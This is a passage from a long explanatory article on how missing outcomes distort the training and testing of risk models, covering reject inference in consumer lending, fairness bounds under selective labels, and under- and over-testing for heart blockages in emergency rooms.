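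Showing judges the PSA affects anyone who later uses the court's decisions as a benchmark. In a 2019 Dane County memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. Decisions made since then no longer show what judges would do without it. In the trial, showing the PSA raised its agreement score by 5.6 points without detectably improving decisions. An evaluator who compared the PSA with later decisions would count that increase in its favor. A new model trained on those decisions would partly learn to copy the PSA, including any mistakes judges had picked up from it.

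Using realized outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the recommendation also affects which outcomes can be observed. If it leads judges to release more moderate-risk defendants, the records will include outcomes for more of them, and the sample will be less heavily filtered. A recommendation to detain has the opposite effect. If judges follow it closely, few defendants in that group will be released, leaving little evidence of whether the algorithm was wrong about them. Courts can limit both problems by recording what the judge saw in each case and continuing to withhold the score in a random share of hearings.

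## Consumer lending: scoring applicants who were turned down

In court, a risk score is usually advice to a judge, but many lenders let a credit model make the decision. The model's decisions then determine which loan outcomes the lender will have as data when it builds its next model.

A credit model, or scorecard, estimates the chance that an applicant will default. The lender trains it on past borrowers and *back-tests* it by comparing its predictions with whether other past borrowers defaulted. The lender then uses the model on every applicant, including the kinds of people it has always turned down.

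*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that receives 500 batches of applications and, after each one, retrains its model on all the loans it has made so far. Among the people the model scored best, about 1.4% defaulted in back-tests on accepted borrowers, compared with 21% in a sample of all applicants. Part of this gap arises because the best-scored accepted borrowers are a more select group than the best-scored people among all applicants. But a lender that relied on the back-test would still expect far fewer defaults than it got.

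Retraining doesn't fix this, because each model's lending decisions determine which repayments the next model is trained on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay, but the first model approves only the 10% who have a certain trait. They all repay, so retraining makes the model favor that trait more strongly, and the other 90% never get a loan. The model is deliberately crude, with a single adjustable number, so it can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. A realistic model wouldn't have to lower the 90%'s scores, but there would still be no repayment data from them to reveal the mistake.

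Retraining can help even when the data cover only accepted applicants. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the model improved as accepted loans accumulated. But the default rate among the applicants it scored best was still, on average, 6 percentage points higher than among those scored best by a model trained on everyone's outcomes.

### Four ways to fill in the missing repayments

Reject inference is any method of using data on rejected applicants to build or test a credit model. An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, half with steady incomes and half with irregular ones. The lender accepts 400 of the 500 people with steady incomes, and 20 of them default (5%). It accepts 100 of the 500 with irregular incomes, and 20 of them default (20%). Overall, 8% of accepted applicants default. The lender wants to know what the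 default rate would have been if it had accepted everyone.

The crudest method records every rejected applicant as a default. That gives 540 defaults, or 54%, which is correct only if every rejected applicant would have defaulted. A model trained on these labels partly learns to repeat past decisions, as does a model trained on data that records untested patients as healthy.

In extrapolation, the lender fits a model to accepted borrowers, uses it to predict whether the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and then trains a final model on the recorded and predicted outcomes together. In the example, 5% of the 100 rejected people with steady incomes and 20% of the 400 with irregular incomes would default. That adds 85 defaults and brings the overall default rate to 12.5%. The method requires selection on observables, so it fails if loan officers turned people down for good reasons that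 aren't in the files.

A variant called parceling allows for such reasons by raising the predicted default rates of rejected applicants. If the lender doubles them, the overall rate becomes 21%. This estimate is accurate only if the multiplier is right, and the lender can't determine the right multiplier from accepted loans.

Reweighting gives accepted borrowers more weight if fewer applicants like them got loans, and it makes no predictions for rejected applicants. Each accepted person with a steady income stands for 1.25 applicants (500/400), and each one with an irregular income stands for 5 (500/100). The weighted number of defaults is 25 + 100 = 125, or 12.5% of the 1,000 applicants. This matches the extrapolated figure because both methods assume selection on observables.

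Reweighting also works only if the lender accepted some applicants of every kind. If a cutoff had excluded everyone with an irregular income, there would be no accepted applicants like them to give extra weight to. Extrapolation would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that a pattern found among people with steady incomes also holds for people with irregular ones.

Lenders can also check whether rejected applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. Suppose credit records show that 200 of the 500 rejected people borrowed from another lender and 50 of them defaulted. Applying that 25% rate to all 500 gives an overall default rate of 16.5%. This assumes that the 200 resemble the other 300, which is doubtful because another lender chose to accept them. It also assumes that people would have repaid or defaulted on the first lender's loan just as they did on the other one, which may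 have been smaller or cheaper.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, show how to relax the assumption that people treat both loans alike. They use default on another loan as a proxy for default on this one, and assume only that the two outcomes match as often for rejected applicants as for accepted ones with the same recorded facts. If the outcomes match for 90% of accepted borrowers, and 25% of similar rejected applicants defaulted on the other loan, then between 15% and 35% of those rejected would have defaulted on this one.

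The same 1,000 applications have produced estimates from 12.5% to 54%, and the accepted loans can't show which is closest, because they would look the same whether 85 or 400 of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. Testing the resulting models on accepted borrowers can even favor the wrong method. An ordinary model is already fitted to such borrowers, so a correction that greatly improves predictions for rejected applicants may slightly worsen predictions for accepted ones, and the test would miss the improvement.

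### A lender that accepted some applicants at random

Kozodoi and colleagues had outcomes for loans approved at random, which most studies of reject inference lack. Monedo, which made small online loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications this way, including many it would normally have refused. The researchers used these loans only for testing. They built their models with 39,579 accepted applications with known outcomes and 18,047 rejected ones with unknown outcomes, each described by 2,409 variables. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

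Of the accepted loans, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of the randomly approved ones. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents all applicants, between 73% and 84% of loans to rejected applicants would have gone bad. Monedo was right to be wary of these applicants, but roughly a fifth of them would have repaid.

The researchers trained models with several kinds of reject inference and tested each one on the random sample. The table's last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the best-scoring applicants, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

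| Training method | AUROC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All rejected applicants labeled bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Rejected applicants labeled by a credit bureau's score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation, with a cutoff between good and bad | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman's selection model, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
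| Kozodoi and colleagues' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labeling every rejected applicant as bad made results much worse. Most of the other standard methods made hardly any difference. Every comparison uses the same 1,967 loans, so gaps of a few tenths of a point between these methods mean little.

The researchers' own method did best, apparently because it was more selective. It discards the rejected applicants who are least like accepted borrowers, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who are most like accepted borrowers, because they add little. A simple model then labels only those remaining applicants it scores as clearly good or bad. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving. The method resulted in 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000 than using accepted loans alone.

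Missing outcomes caused more trouble in testing than in training. When the researchers estimated a model's AUROC from accepted loans alone, the typical error was 0.123, much larger than the difference between most of the methods in the table. Reweighting the test data didn't reduce the error, which was 0.128.

The researchers instead include rejected applicants in the test and assign their outcomes at random, using the lender's existing risk scores as probabilities. A rejected applicant with a score of 70% counts as a bad loan in about 70% of the draws. They compute the model's performance in each draw and average the results. This reduced the typical error in AUROC to 0.011, and the error in the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

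The method is still imputation, and Monedo was a favorable place to try it because its approvals were fully automated, so private information could have had little effect on them. Lenders whose staff often overrule the model may get worse results. In simulations where staff overruled the model based on a fact it lacked, the method's estimates became less accurate but remained much better than estimates from accepted loans alone. When staff changed more than about a fifth of decisions, a Heckman-style model did better than the researchers' own training method.

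Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that on an average loan of $375, their training method would add $2.97 in profit and their testing method would add $29.27 by helping the lender choose how many people to accept. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, that better testing could add at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. Both profit estimates also depend on loan terms assumed from US statistics. The finding that better testing adds more profit than better training seems more reliable than either amount.

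### What it costs to buy the missing outcomes

Any lender can get a sample like Monedo's by making some loans that it expects to lose money on. Suppose a lender would normally turn down 10,000 applicants a year, but lends to 300 of them chosen at random. If 60 default, the estimated default rate is 20%. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300), or about 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 4.5 points. The default rate among all 10,000 would therefore probably be between 15.5% and 24.5%. Without the sample or any further assumption, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

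Say a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $600. The 240 repaid loans earn $24,000 and the 60 defaults cost $36,000, so the lender loses $12,000 to get the information. It would break even at a default rate of one in seven, or 14.3%. The whole estimated range is above that, so the lender learns that it was right not to accept everyone.

The test is worth more if some of the rejected applicants are good risks. Suppose the lender looks at the third that a new model scores as safest. About 100 of the 300 test loans fall in this group, and 6 default. The group's true default rate is probably between 2% and 13%, which is below the break-even point. If it is 6%, lending to all 3,333 such applicants would earn about $193,000 a year. At 13%, it would still earn $30,000. The lender must define the group before seeing the results, because otherwise it will tend to choose a group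 that had few defaults by chance.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many loans, at a cost of $48,000. Defaults can also damage borrowers' credit records and leave them with debts they can't repay. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad, roughly 530 more than if it had chosen the same number of borrowers in its usual way. A lender can limit the harm by making the test loans small, or by sampling mostly from people just below its cutoff, though it will then learn less about everyone else.

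On April 17, 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their guidance on checking models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. Those other models would include the credit models described here.

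The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." The guidance alone therefore can't require a bank to find out how rejected applicants would have repaid.

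### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Missing outcomes also affect whether a lender can tell how its model treats different groups. Two models can be equally accurate overall but give one group very different scores. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, developed a way to search all models of a given type whose average error is close to an existing model's, for example within 1%. The search finds the model with the smallest or largest disparity, such as the difference between two groups' average predicted risk.

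They tested it on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from people who were new to the bank. They measured the disparity between applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of regions and all other applicants. People from the disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the loans. Overall, 44.9% of applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Outcomes were missing for people the bank refused and for people who turned down its offer.

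To check the results for all applicants, Coston and colleagues simulated the missing outcomes. They fitted one model of who got a loan and another of who defaulted, then used both to generate a loan decision and a repayment outcome for every applicant. They hid the outcomes of people without a simulated loan during training and included them in the final test.

When the search used extrapolated outcomes for people without loans, it found models with smaller disparities than the standard models and a similar AUROC. Only one of the models trained just on funded loans had a smaller disparity, and it was less accurate. Testing only on funded loans made every method's disparity look smaller than it was and made the models trained only on those loans look more accurate than they were.

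The simulated decisions depended only on recorded facts, which guaranteed selection on observables. The simulation therefore can't show that extrapolation works for the bank's real applicants. But it does show that testing on funded loans can hide a disparity even if the lender has no private information.

In a second application, Coston and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They searched through simple models, based on age and number of earlier offenses, that were about as accurate as COMPAS. Depending on the model, the average predicted risk for Black defendants was anywhere from 6 percentage points lower than for white defendants to 12 points higher. COMPAS's own gap was 19 points. The comparison did not correct for missing outcomes, since the data left out people who stayed in jail.

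### Allowing for private information

Rambachan and colleagues studied a larger set of applications to the same bank without assuming selection on observables. Applicants may know things the bank doesn't record, such as whether a competitor has offered them a loan, and these may affect both whether they accept the bank's offer and whether they repay.

The method limits how different people with and without loans can be. The analyst chooses a number, Γ, and assumes that people without loans would default at between 1 and Γ times the rate of funded borrowers with the same recorded facts. If m is the default rate among those borrowers and u is the share of similar applicants without loans, the default rate for all of them lies between

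m and m × (1 + u(Γ − 1))

For example, if m is 3%, two-thirds of similar applicants have no loan and Γ is 2, the rate is between 3% and 5%. Setting Γ to 1 assumes selection on observables, and raising it far enough gives the worst-case upper bound. Rambachan and colleagues combine these ranges across all kinds of applicants to bound a model's performance.

The data covered 372,346 applications, about a third of which led to loans. With Γ at 1, a basic credit model had an AUROC of 0.637. With Γ at 1.5, its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The researchers also built a second model using the highest default rates allowed when Γ is 2. If the bank lent only to the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching to this model would reverse the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

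The basic model's mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those with above-median incomes. Missing outcomes could explain this gap only if Γ were at least 1.69, meaning that people without loans might default at least 1.69 times as often as similar people with loans.

Reporting a result this way is useful because readers can judge whether the number is plausible. Lenders can't learn the true ratio from accepted loans, though a random sample could help them estimate it. A raw comparison of default rates would not give the ratio. Monedo's rejected applicants were about twice as likely as its accepted ones to be bad risks, but much of that difference was presumably visible in their files.

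The income gap may have little to do with how well the model ranks people. Only 2.0% of funded loans defaulted, so predicting a 2% risk for every borrower would produce a squared error of about 0.02. The model's error among funded loans was 0.143, which suggests its predicted risks were much too high. If they were especially inflated for low-income applicants, that alone could create the gap. The AUROC, which depends only on ranking, was slightly higher for low-income applicants (0.616) than for high-income ones (0.603).

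### Whether a less discriminatory alternative exists

These uncertainties can matter in a legal dispute. US employment law bars an employer from using a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group if another procedure would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Coston and colleagues describe financial regulators similarly asking whether lenders could have made more loans to minority applicants without affecting default rates.

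Liu and colleagues, in their work on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, define a *less discriminatory alternative* as a model that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as another, and strictly better in one of these respects. When missing outcomes are unrestricted, they measure fairness by the gap in approval rates. They count an error whenever the model approves someone who would default or refuses someone who would repay.

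Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with a steady income and refuses everyone else. In group A, 80 of 100 applicants have steady incomes, and in group B, 40 of 100 do, so the approval rates are 80% and 40%. Approving everyone would close the gap. It would also be at least as accurate as the model for any group in which at least half of the refused applicants would repay.

Loan officers had lent to some of these people before the lender adopted the model. In group A, 12 of the 20 people with irregular incomes got loans and 11 repaid, which is more than half of the 20. In group B, 20 of the 60 got loans and 14 repaid. Nobody knows how many of the other 40 would have repaid. Approving everyone is a less discriminatory alternative only if at least 16 of them would have, which would bring group B to half.

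Suppose that officers had lent to 40 of the 60 people in group B and 32 had repaid. Even if the other 20 would all have defaulted, more than half of the 60 would have repaid. Approving everyone is then more accurate for both groups and fairer, whatever the missing outcomes are.

Liu and colleagues prove that a single check can find every case of this kind. The analyst fills in each missing outcome so that the existing model is right about it, recording a default for anyone the model refuses and a repayment for anyone it approves. These outcomes are the least favorable to any alternative model, so if one is still more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in approvals, the same will hold for every possible set of missing outcomes. Their method also identifies the model with the largest guaranteed improvement. If no model passes, the existing one may or may not be the best available,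 and determining which would require further assumptions.

The proof covers only this way of counting errors, which treats a default and a wrongly refused loan as equally bad, but lenders usually lose much more from a default. In the second version of the example, 8 of the 40 funded borrowers in group B (20%) defaulted. A lender that breaks even at a 14.3% default rate could reply that the supposedly better alternative would lose money on those borrowers. Liu and colleagues are working on other ways of counting errors, and their October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the method to real loans.

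The method also requires some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults for every kind of applicant. A lender that has always applied a strict cutoff has neither for applicants below it. It would have to accept some of them, perhaps at random, before anyone could use this method to look for a fairer model.

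## Heart attack testing in emergency rooms

Researchers can follow emergency patients who didn't get an invasive heart test and look for signs of a blocked artery that doctors missed. Doctors can't reasonably choose patients for the test at random, whereas a lender can learn how rejected applicants would have repaid by lending to some of them.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used this approach to study whether doctors test the right people. A 2023 revision changed some of the figures.

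### The patients and the tests

Doctors have two main tests for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A stress test monitors the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. It costs about $4,000 and can suggest a blockage but not confirm one. In catheterization, a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. This costs about $28,000 and carries a small risk of stroke, but it shows definitively whether there is one. The cardiologist can open a blocked artery during the same procedure by inserting a small metal tube called a stent.

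The data cover 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a leading US teaching hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out people who were unlikely to benefit from invasive treatment, such as those aged 80 or over or with advanced cancer or dementia. They kept people whose complaints seemed unrelated to the heart, because a blockage can cause vague symptoms and the records listed only the main symptom.

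Doctors ordered one of the two tests within ten days of 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery. The agreement score is almost useless when testing is this rare, because a model that never recommended a test would agree with the doctors about 97% of the time.

### Yield by predicted risk

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict a test's *yield*, meaning whether it would lead to a stent or bypass. They reasoned that a cardiologist would not put a patient through emergency catheterization without intending to treat any blockage it found. The model combines boosted decision trees with LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful variables. Its 16,405 inputs include earlier diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom, but nothing doctors learned after the patient reached the triage desk. The researchers trained it on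 three-quarters of the patients and tested it on the rest.

The table divides the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column applies the same risk cutoffs to all patients, tested or not.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per year of life gained | Share of patients doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second fifth | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
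| Third fifth | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth fifth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

The researchers calculated the cost figures by dividing the cost of testing and treatment by the years of life that treatment would save. They estimated each patient's life expectancy and assumed, based on clinical trials, that timely treatment prevents a quarter of the harm from a blockage. If it prevented 20% or 30%, the cost in the lowest group would be about $2.0 million or $1.0 million, respectively.

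On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life gained, which is below a common limit of $150,000. But if the hospital dropped every test that predictably cost more than that limit, it would drop 62.4% of them.

This evidence of over-testing needs no imputation. Doctors' private information can't explain it either, because they had already used whatever they knew to choose whom to test, and their tests of patients in the lowest group still almost never led to treatment. One negative test isn't a mistake, but a rate of nearly 99 negative tests in 100 suggests that the doctors set their threshold for testing too low or misjudged the risk.

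The calculation's main weakness is that it gives no value to knowing that a patient does not have a blockage, an omission Obermeyer notes in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*. Patients and doctors may value that reassurance, but it would have to be worth a great deal to justify the tests in the lowest group.

Some of the waste also comes from the choice of test. The *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021) reports that even in the highest-risk group, stress tests cost more than $465,000 per year of life gained, while catheterization cost about $40,000. Part of the saving could therefore come from doing fewer stress tests, which doesn't require a model to choose the patients.

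### Why under-testing is harder to show

Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group, and 42.9% of those tests led to treatment. Imputation, which here means assuming that about 43% of the untested patients also needed treatment, gives an absurd answer. In the test data, doctors found 266 patients who needed treatment. The model's predictions imply that testing the remaining high-risk patients would have found another 2,738, which would mean doctors missed about nine in ten. Studies from before these tests became common estimated that emergency doctors missed between 2% and 11% of blockages.

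The likely explanation is that doctors had information the model didn't use. One example is the ECG tracing, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out of the main model because only 29.4% of visits included one. ST elevation is a change in the tracing that can signal a blocked artery. Among patients who had an ECG, those with ST elevation were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk, and their tests were 24.7 points more likely to lead to treatment. These doctors used the ECG well, whereas the New York bail judges seem to have done worse because of what they saw outside the files.

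The researchers then built a second model that included the ECG. It lowered the predicted risk of 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones. The drop probably overstates what the ECG adds. According to the appendix, the second model was also trained on untested patients' outcomes, and one of its inputs recorded whether the doctor had ordered a test. Either change could lower the predictions for untested patients even if the ECG contained no new information.

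### Following the untested patients

Since imputation was unreliable, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients in the 30 days after their visit. They counted deaths from any cause, life-threatening heart rhythms, and heart attack diagnoses confirmed by a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. If doctors had good reasons to think these patients were safe, few of them should have had any of these adverse events.

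The benchmark was a 30-day event rate of 2%, the highest that widely used medical guidelines accept among untested patients. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so testing everyone would make no sense. In the highest of ten risk groups, however, the rate was 15.6%, and in the second highest it was 6.8%.

Those two groups are small, with 0.15% and 0.75% of untested patients, or roughly 90 and 450 visits in the test data and about 14 and 31 events. Their combined rate of 8.3% is still far above the 2% benchmark. The appendix, written for an earlier version, gives 5.9% for the riskiest fifth, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The exact rate is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain why it exceeds 2%.

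These events show that the patients were at high risk, but not that a test would have helped them. A doctor might have recognized the danger and decided that the patient was too frail for invasive treatment. The researchers had already left out untested patients with a positive troponin test or a recorded diagnosis of heart damage, because their doctors presumably knew about the problem. They then looked only at patients whose doctors did not seem to suspect a heart problem.

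Doctors order an ECG and a troponin test on the slightest suspicion, even for patients too ill for catheterization, because the results also guide drug treatment and monitoring. In the highest-risk quarter, 19.1% of patients had neither a heart test nor an ECG, and 4.3% of them had an adverse event. In the same quarter, 41.2% had neither a heart test nor a troponin test, and 6.6% of them had an event. The rate for all untested patients in the quarter was 7.5%.

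So some doctors had good reasons not to test, but many high-risk patients seem to have been overlooked. The troponin result is stronger than the ECG result. In the appendix, the rate for patients in the riskiest fifth who had no ECG is 4.2%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true rate could be below 2%.

### What 30-day events miss

Later events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, and the recorded rate can be too high or too low. It can be too low because some blockages cause no event within 30 days, and damage such as heart failure may take years to appear. The hospital's records also miss patients who went elsewhere, and there was an unaffiliated hospital two blocks away, but the researchers found deaths in Social Security data.

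Some patients die of something unrelated to the heart or develop a new blockage after the visit. The 2% benchmark allows for some unrelated events, but it comes largely from studies of patients doctors were already evaluating for a possible heart attack. A broader mix of emergency patients may have more unrelated deaths. But deaths don't account for the whole result. In the highest-risk quarter of untested patients, 4.9% had a confirmed heart attack or a dangerous heart rhythm.

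Follow-up can also start with patients who turned out to be seriously ill and look back. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* examined Medicare patients admitted as emergencies with one of ten dangerous conditions, and checked for signs of a missed diagnosis in the nine days before admission. After adjusting for how often patients visit emergency departments anyway, it estimated a possible error in 3.2% of cases. The method can't count people who died at home or never got the right diagnosis. The 3.2% is also a share of admitted patients, so it isn't comparable with the event rates among untested patients.

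### Shifts that test more

Following untested patients shows who was in danger, but finding out whether testing would have helped requires comparing similar patients who were tested at different rates. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could do this because some triage teams' shifts led to more tests than others. Triage staff can influence testing, for example when a nurse notices that a patient with chest pain is sweating and tells the doctor. Patients don't choose their triage team, so after adjusting for the hour, day and season, people who arrive on high- and low-testing shifts should be similar. The New York bail studies compared strict and lenient judges for the same reason.

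The researchers identified 3,951 shifts and, for each patient, calculated the testing rate among the other patients on the same shift. They then compared outcomes after 123,289 first visits. On average, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to a patient's health. Judged by this average alone, the extra tests would seem worthless.

By contrast, patients in the highest-risk fifth, who made up only about 1.5% of visits, were about a third less likely to die within a year if they arrived on the highest-testing shifts instead of the lowest. The reduction was 2.5 or 2.6 percentage points from a death rate of 7.7%; the paper gives both figures.

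This is good evidence that testing helps some high-risk patients, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. In this group, 32.3% of patients got tested on the highest-testing quarter of shifts and 5.8% on the lowest-testing quarter. That is 265 extra tests per 1,000 patients, and if 43% led to treatment, 114 more people would get a stent or bypass. If treatment cuts deaths by a quarter, in line with the paper's cost calculation, it could prevent 26 deaths only if 104 of those 114 people would have died within a year without it. But only 77 in every 1,000 patients in this group died.

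Treatment may help more here than in the trials, where the comparison patients already had a diagnosis and were getting drugs. But that seems unlikely to fully explain such a large gap. Chance may have inflated the estimate, whose margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the reported one. Triage teams that were alert to heart problems may also have helped in other ways, such as starting drugs or monitoring sooner. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would also have helped low-risk patients, who did no better. That argument counts against better care for all patients, but not against better care for heart patients in particular.

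Low-risk patients did slightly worse on high-testing shifts. Needless tests may have harmed some of them, or the patients on those shifts may have been slightly sicker. Patients' recorded characteristics were mostly similar across shifts, although predicted risk was very slightly higher on the high-testing ones.

The shifts also show why a hospital can't fix the problem just by testing less. Testing rates were more than 80% lower in the lowest-testing quarter of shifts than in the highest-testing quarter, both for the lowest-risk patients (0.4% compared with 3.0%) and for the highest-risk patients (5.8% compared with 32.3%).

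### How many tests would change

Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate how many tests the hospital should add by supposing that all high-risk patients arrived on high-testing shifts. If only the highest-risk fifth benefits, the hospital should do 15.6% more tests. If every risk group benefits as much as the tested patients in it did, the hospital should do 99.5% more. The second estimate is much less reliable because it uses the kind of imputation the researchers had rejected.

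With the lower figure, the hospital would do 47% fewer tests in total, and 29% of the remaining tests would go to patients whom doctors don't test now. The average cost per year of life gained would fall from $89,714 to $59,390. Like contraction, this method provides no information about people whom even the highest-testing shifts would not test.

The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States. They classed 52.6% of tests as wasteful and estimated that hospitals should add tests equal to at least 17.9% of the current number. The Medicare data didn't include ECGs, blood test results or shift times, so the researchers couldn't repeat their checks on under-testing. The evidence for wasted tests is stronger because it again comes from the test results.

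### What a model would learn from the doctors

In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer warns that models trained on doctors' judgments will repeat the doctors' errors on a larger scale. Emergency room data suggest that some of those errors would come from overlooking useful information. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built LASSO models of a test's yield with different numbers of variables and checked how well each matched doctors' testing decisions. The model that best matched those decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted yield used 224. The larger model's additional information helped predict which tests would lead to treatment but had no detectable relationship with whom doctors tested.

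Doctors also put too much weight on typical symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. A model trained to predict doctors' testing decisions would recommend too many tests for patients with chest pain and miss patients whose risk shows up only in many small signs.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since unrecorded facts could affect some of the comparisons. Time pressure may also partly explain why doctors rely on few variables. Unlike software, an emergency doctor can't review thousands of entries from two years of records before deciding on a test.

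### ECG models that rank patients backwards

Training on test results avoids copying doctors' choices, but it brings back the problem that results exist only for the patients doctors chose to test. For example, the three ECG models from Schubert and colleagues, described in the first section, did well among catheterized patients, but among untested patients, those they rated as safer were more likely to have an adverse event.

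Another invented example shows how a ranking can reverse. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal tracing and 100 have an abnormal one. Doctors catheterize 90 of the 100 with an abnormal tracing. They catheterize only 80 of the 1,000 with a normal tracing, choosing those with severe pain or worrying blood results.

| ECG tracing | Blockage, all patients | Blockage, tested patients | Blockage, untested patients |
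|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 920 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 30 of 100 (30%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

An abnormal tracing actually carries six times the risk of a normal one. But among tested patients, 50% of those with normal tracings have blockages, compared with 30% of those with abnormal ones, so a model trained on these patients ranks normal tracings as riskier. Its AUROC would be about 0.60 among tested patients and 0.39 among untested ones. More data from the same hospital would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

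The ranking is right for the tested patients, but it is a mistake to apply it to people who have a normal ECG and nothing else wrong.

In simulations, Schubert and colleagues found that the ranking reversed only when doctors' testing was selective and much of the disease did not show on the ECG. When testing was fully selective, the AUROC fell below 0.5 once disease that the ECG did not show made up about 35% to 40% of cases.

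Reweighting didn't help if it used only the ECG. In the example above, half of the tested patients with normal tracings would still have a blockage, however much weight they were given. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.378, reweighting by the ECG alone didn't change the AUROC. Weights that also used the doctors' hidden information raised it to 0.638, but a real hospital could use such weights only if it had recorded that information.

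Training only on disease that shows in the tracing also gave 0.638 in the simulation. To test this on real patients, Schubert and colleagues used ECGs from 18,909 people in Chongqing, China, who had all had their heart arteries X-rayed. They trained separate models for different forms of heart disease and applied them to the untested patients in the US emergency data. The models for three types of heart attack still tended to give higher scores to patients at higher risk. The best model was the one for a fully or almost fully blocked artery. Among the untested patients, 2.7% of the tenth it scored lowest had an adverse event within 30 days, compared with 30.5% of the tenth it scored highest.

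The model for unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart that doesn't kill detectable amounts of muscle, ranked patients backwards. Event rates fell from 34.3% in the tenth of patients with the lowest scores to 5.7% in the tenth with the highest. A model trained on all the conditions together did little better than chance (AUROC 0.517), because patients with very high or very low scores both had many events.

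Selective testing may not be the only reason the angina model failed. In the Chongqing data, each patient with this kind of heart disease was in only one category, so everyone with a heart attack counted as not having unstable angina. Heart attacks made up almost a quarter of the training cases labeled negative. The model could have learned to give low scores to tracings that show a heart attack, which would produce a backwards ranking even if doctors had tested everyone. This doesn't explain the results of the three models trained on US patients, whose label was treatment with a stent or bypass.

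The outcome is the weak point for those three. Among the untested patients, 12.7% had an adverse event within 30 days, compared with 1.1% in the study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer. The two studies selected patients differently, but a rate this high suggests that many of these patients had serious illnesses their doctors knew about. If doctors avoid operating on very frail patients, a model trained to predict operations could also learn to give frail patients low scores, even though they are more likely to die. The models predicted deaths poorly, with an AUROC of 0.387 to 0.442, which is consistent with either explanation.

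The study shows that good results among tested patients did not carry over to untested ones, but it is less certain how much of the reversal came from missed blockages. Either way, a hospital that wanted to use such a model on everyone who arrives with chest pain would have reason to distrust it.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on testing. Obermeyer describes a model trained on 401,765 ECGs to predict sudden cardiac death, using death certificates, which exist whether or not a doctor suspected heart disease. The model predicts death rather than a treatable blockage, so a doctor would still need to find out what was wrong.

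### Using known disease rates

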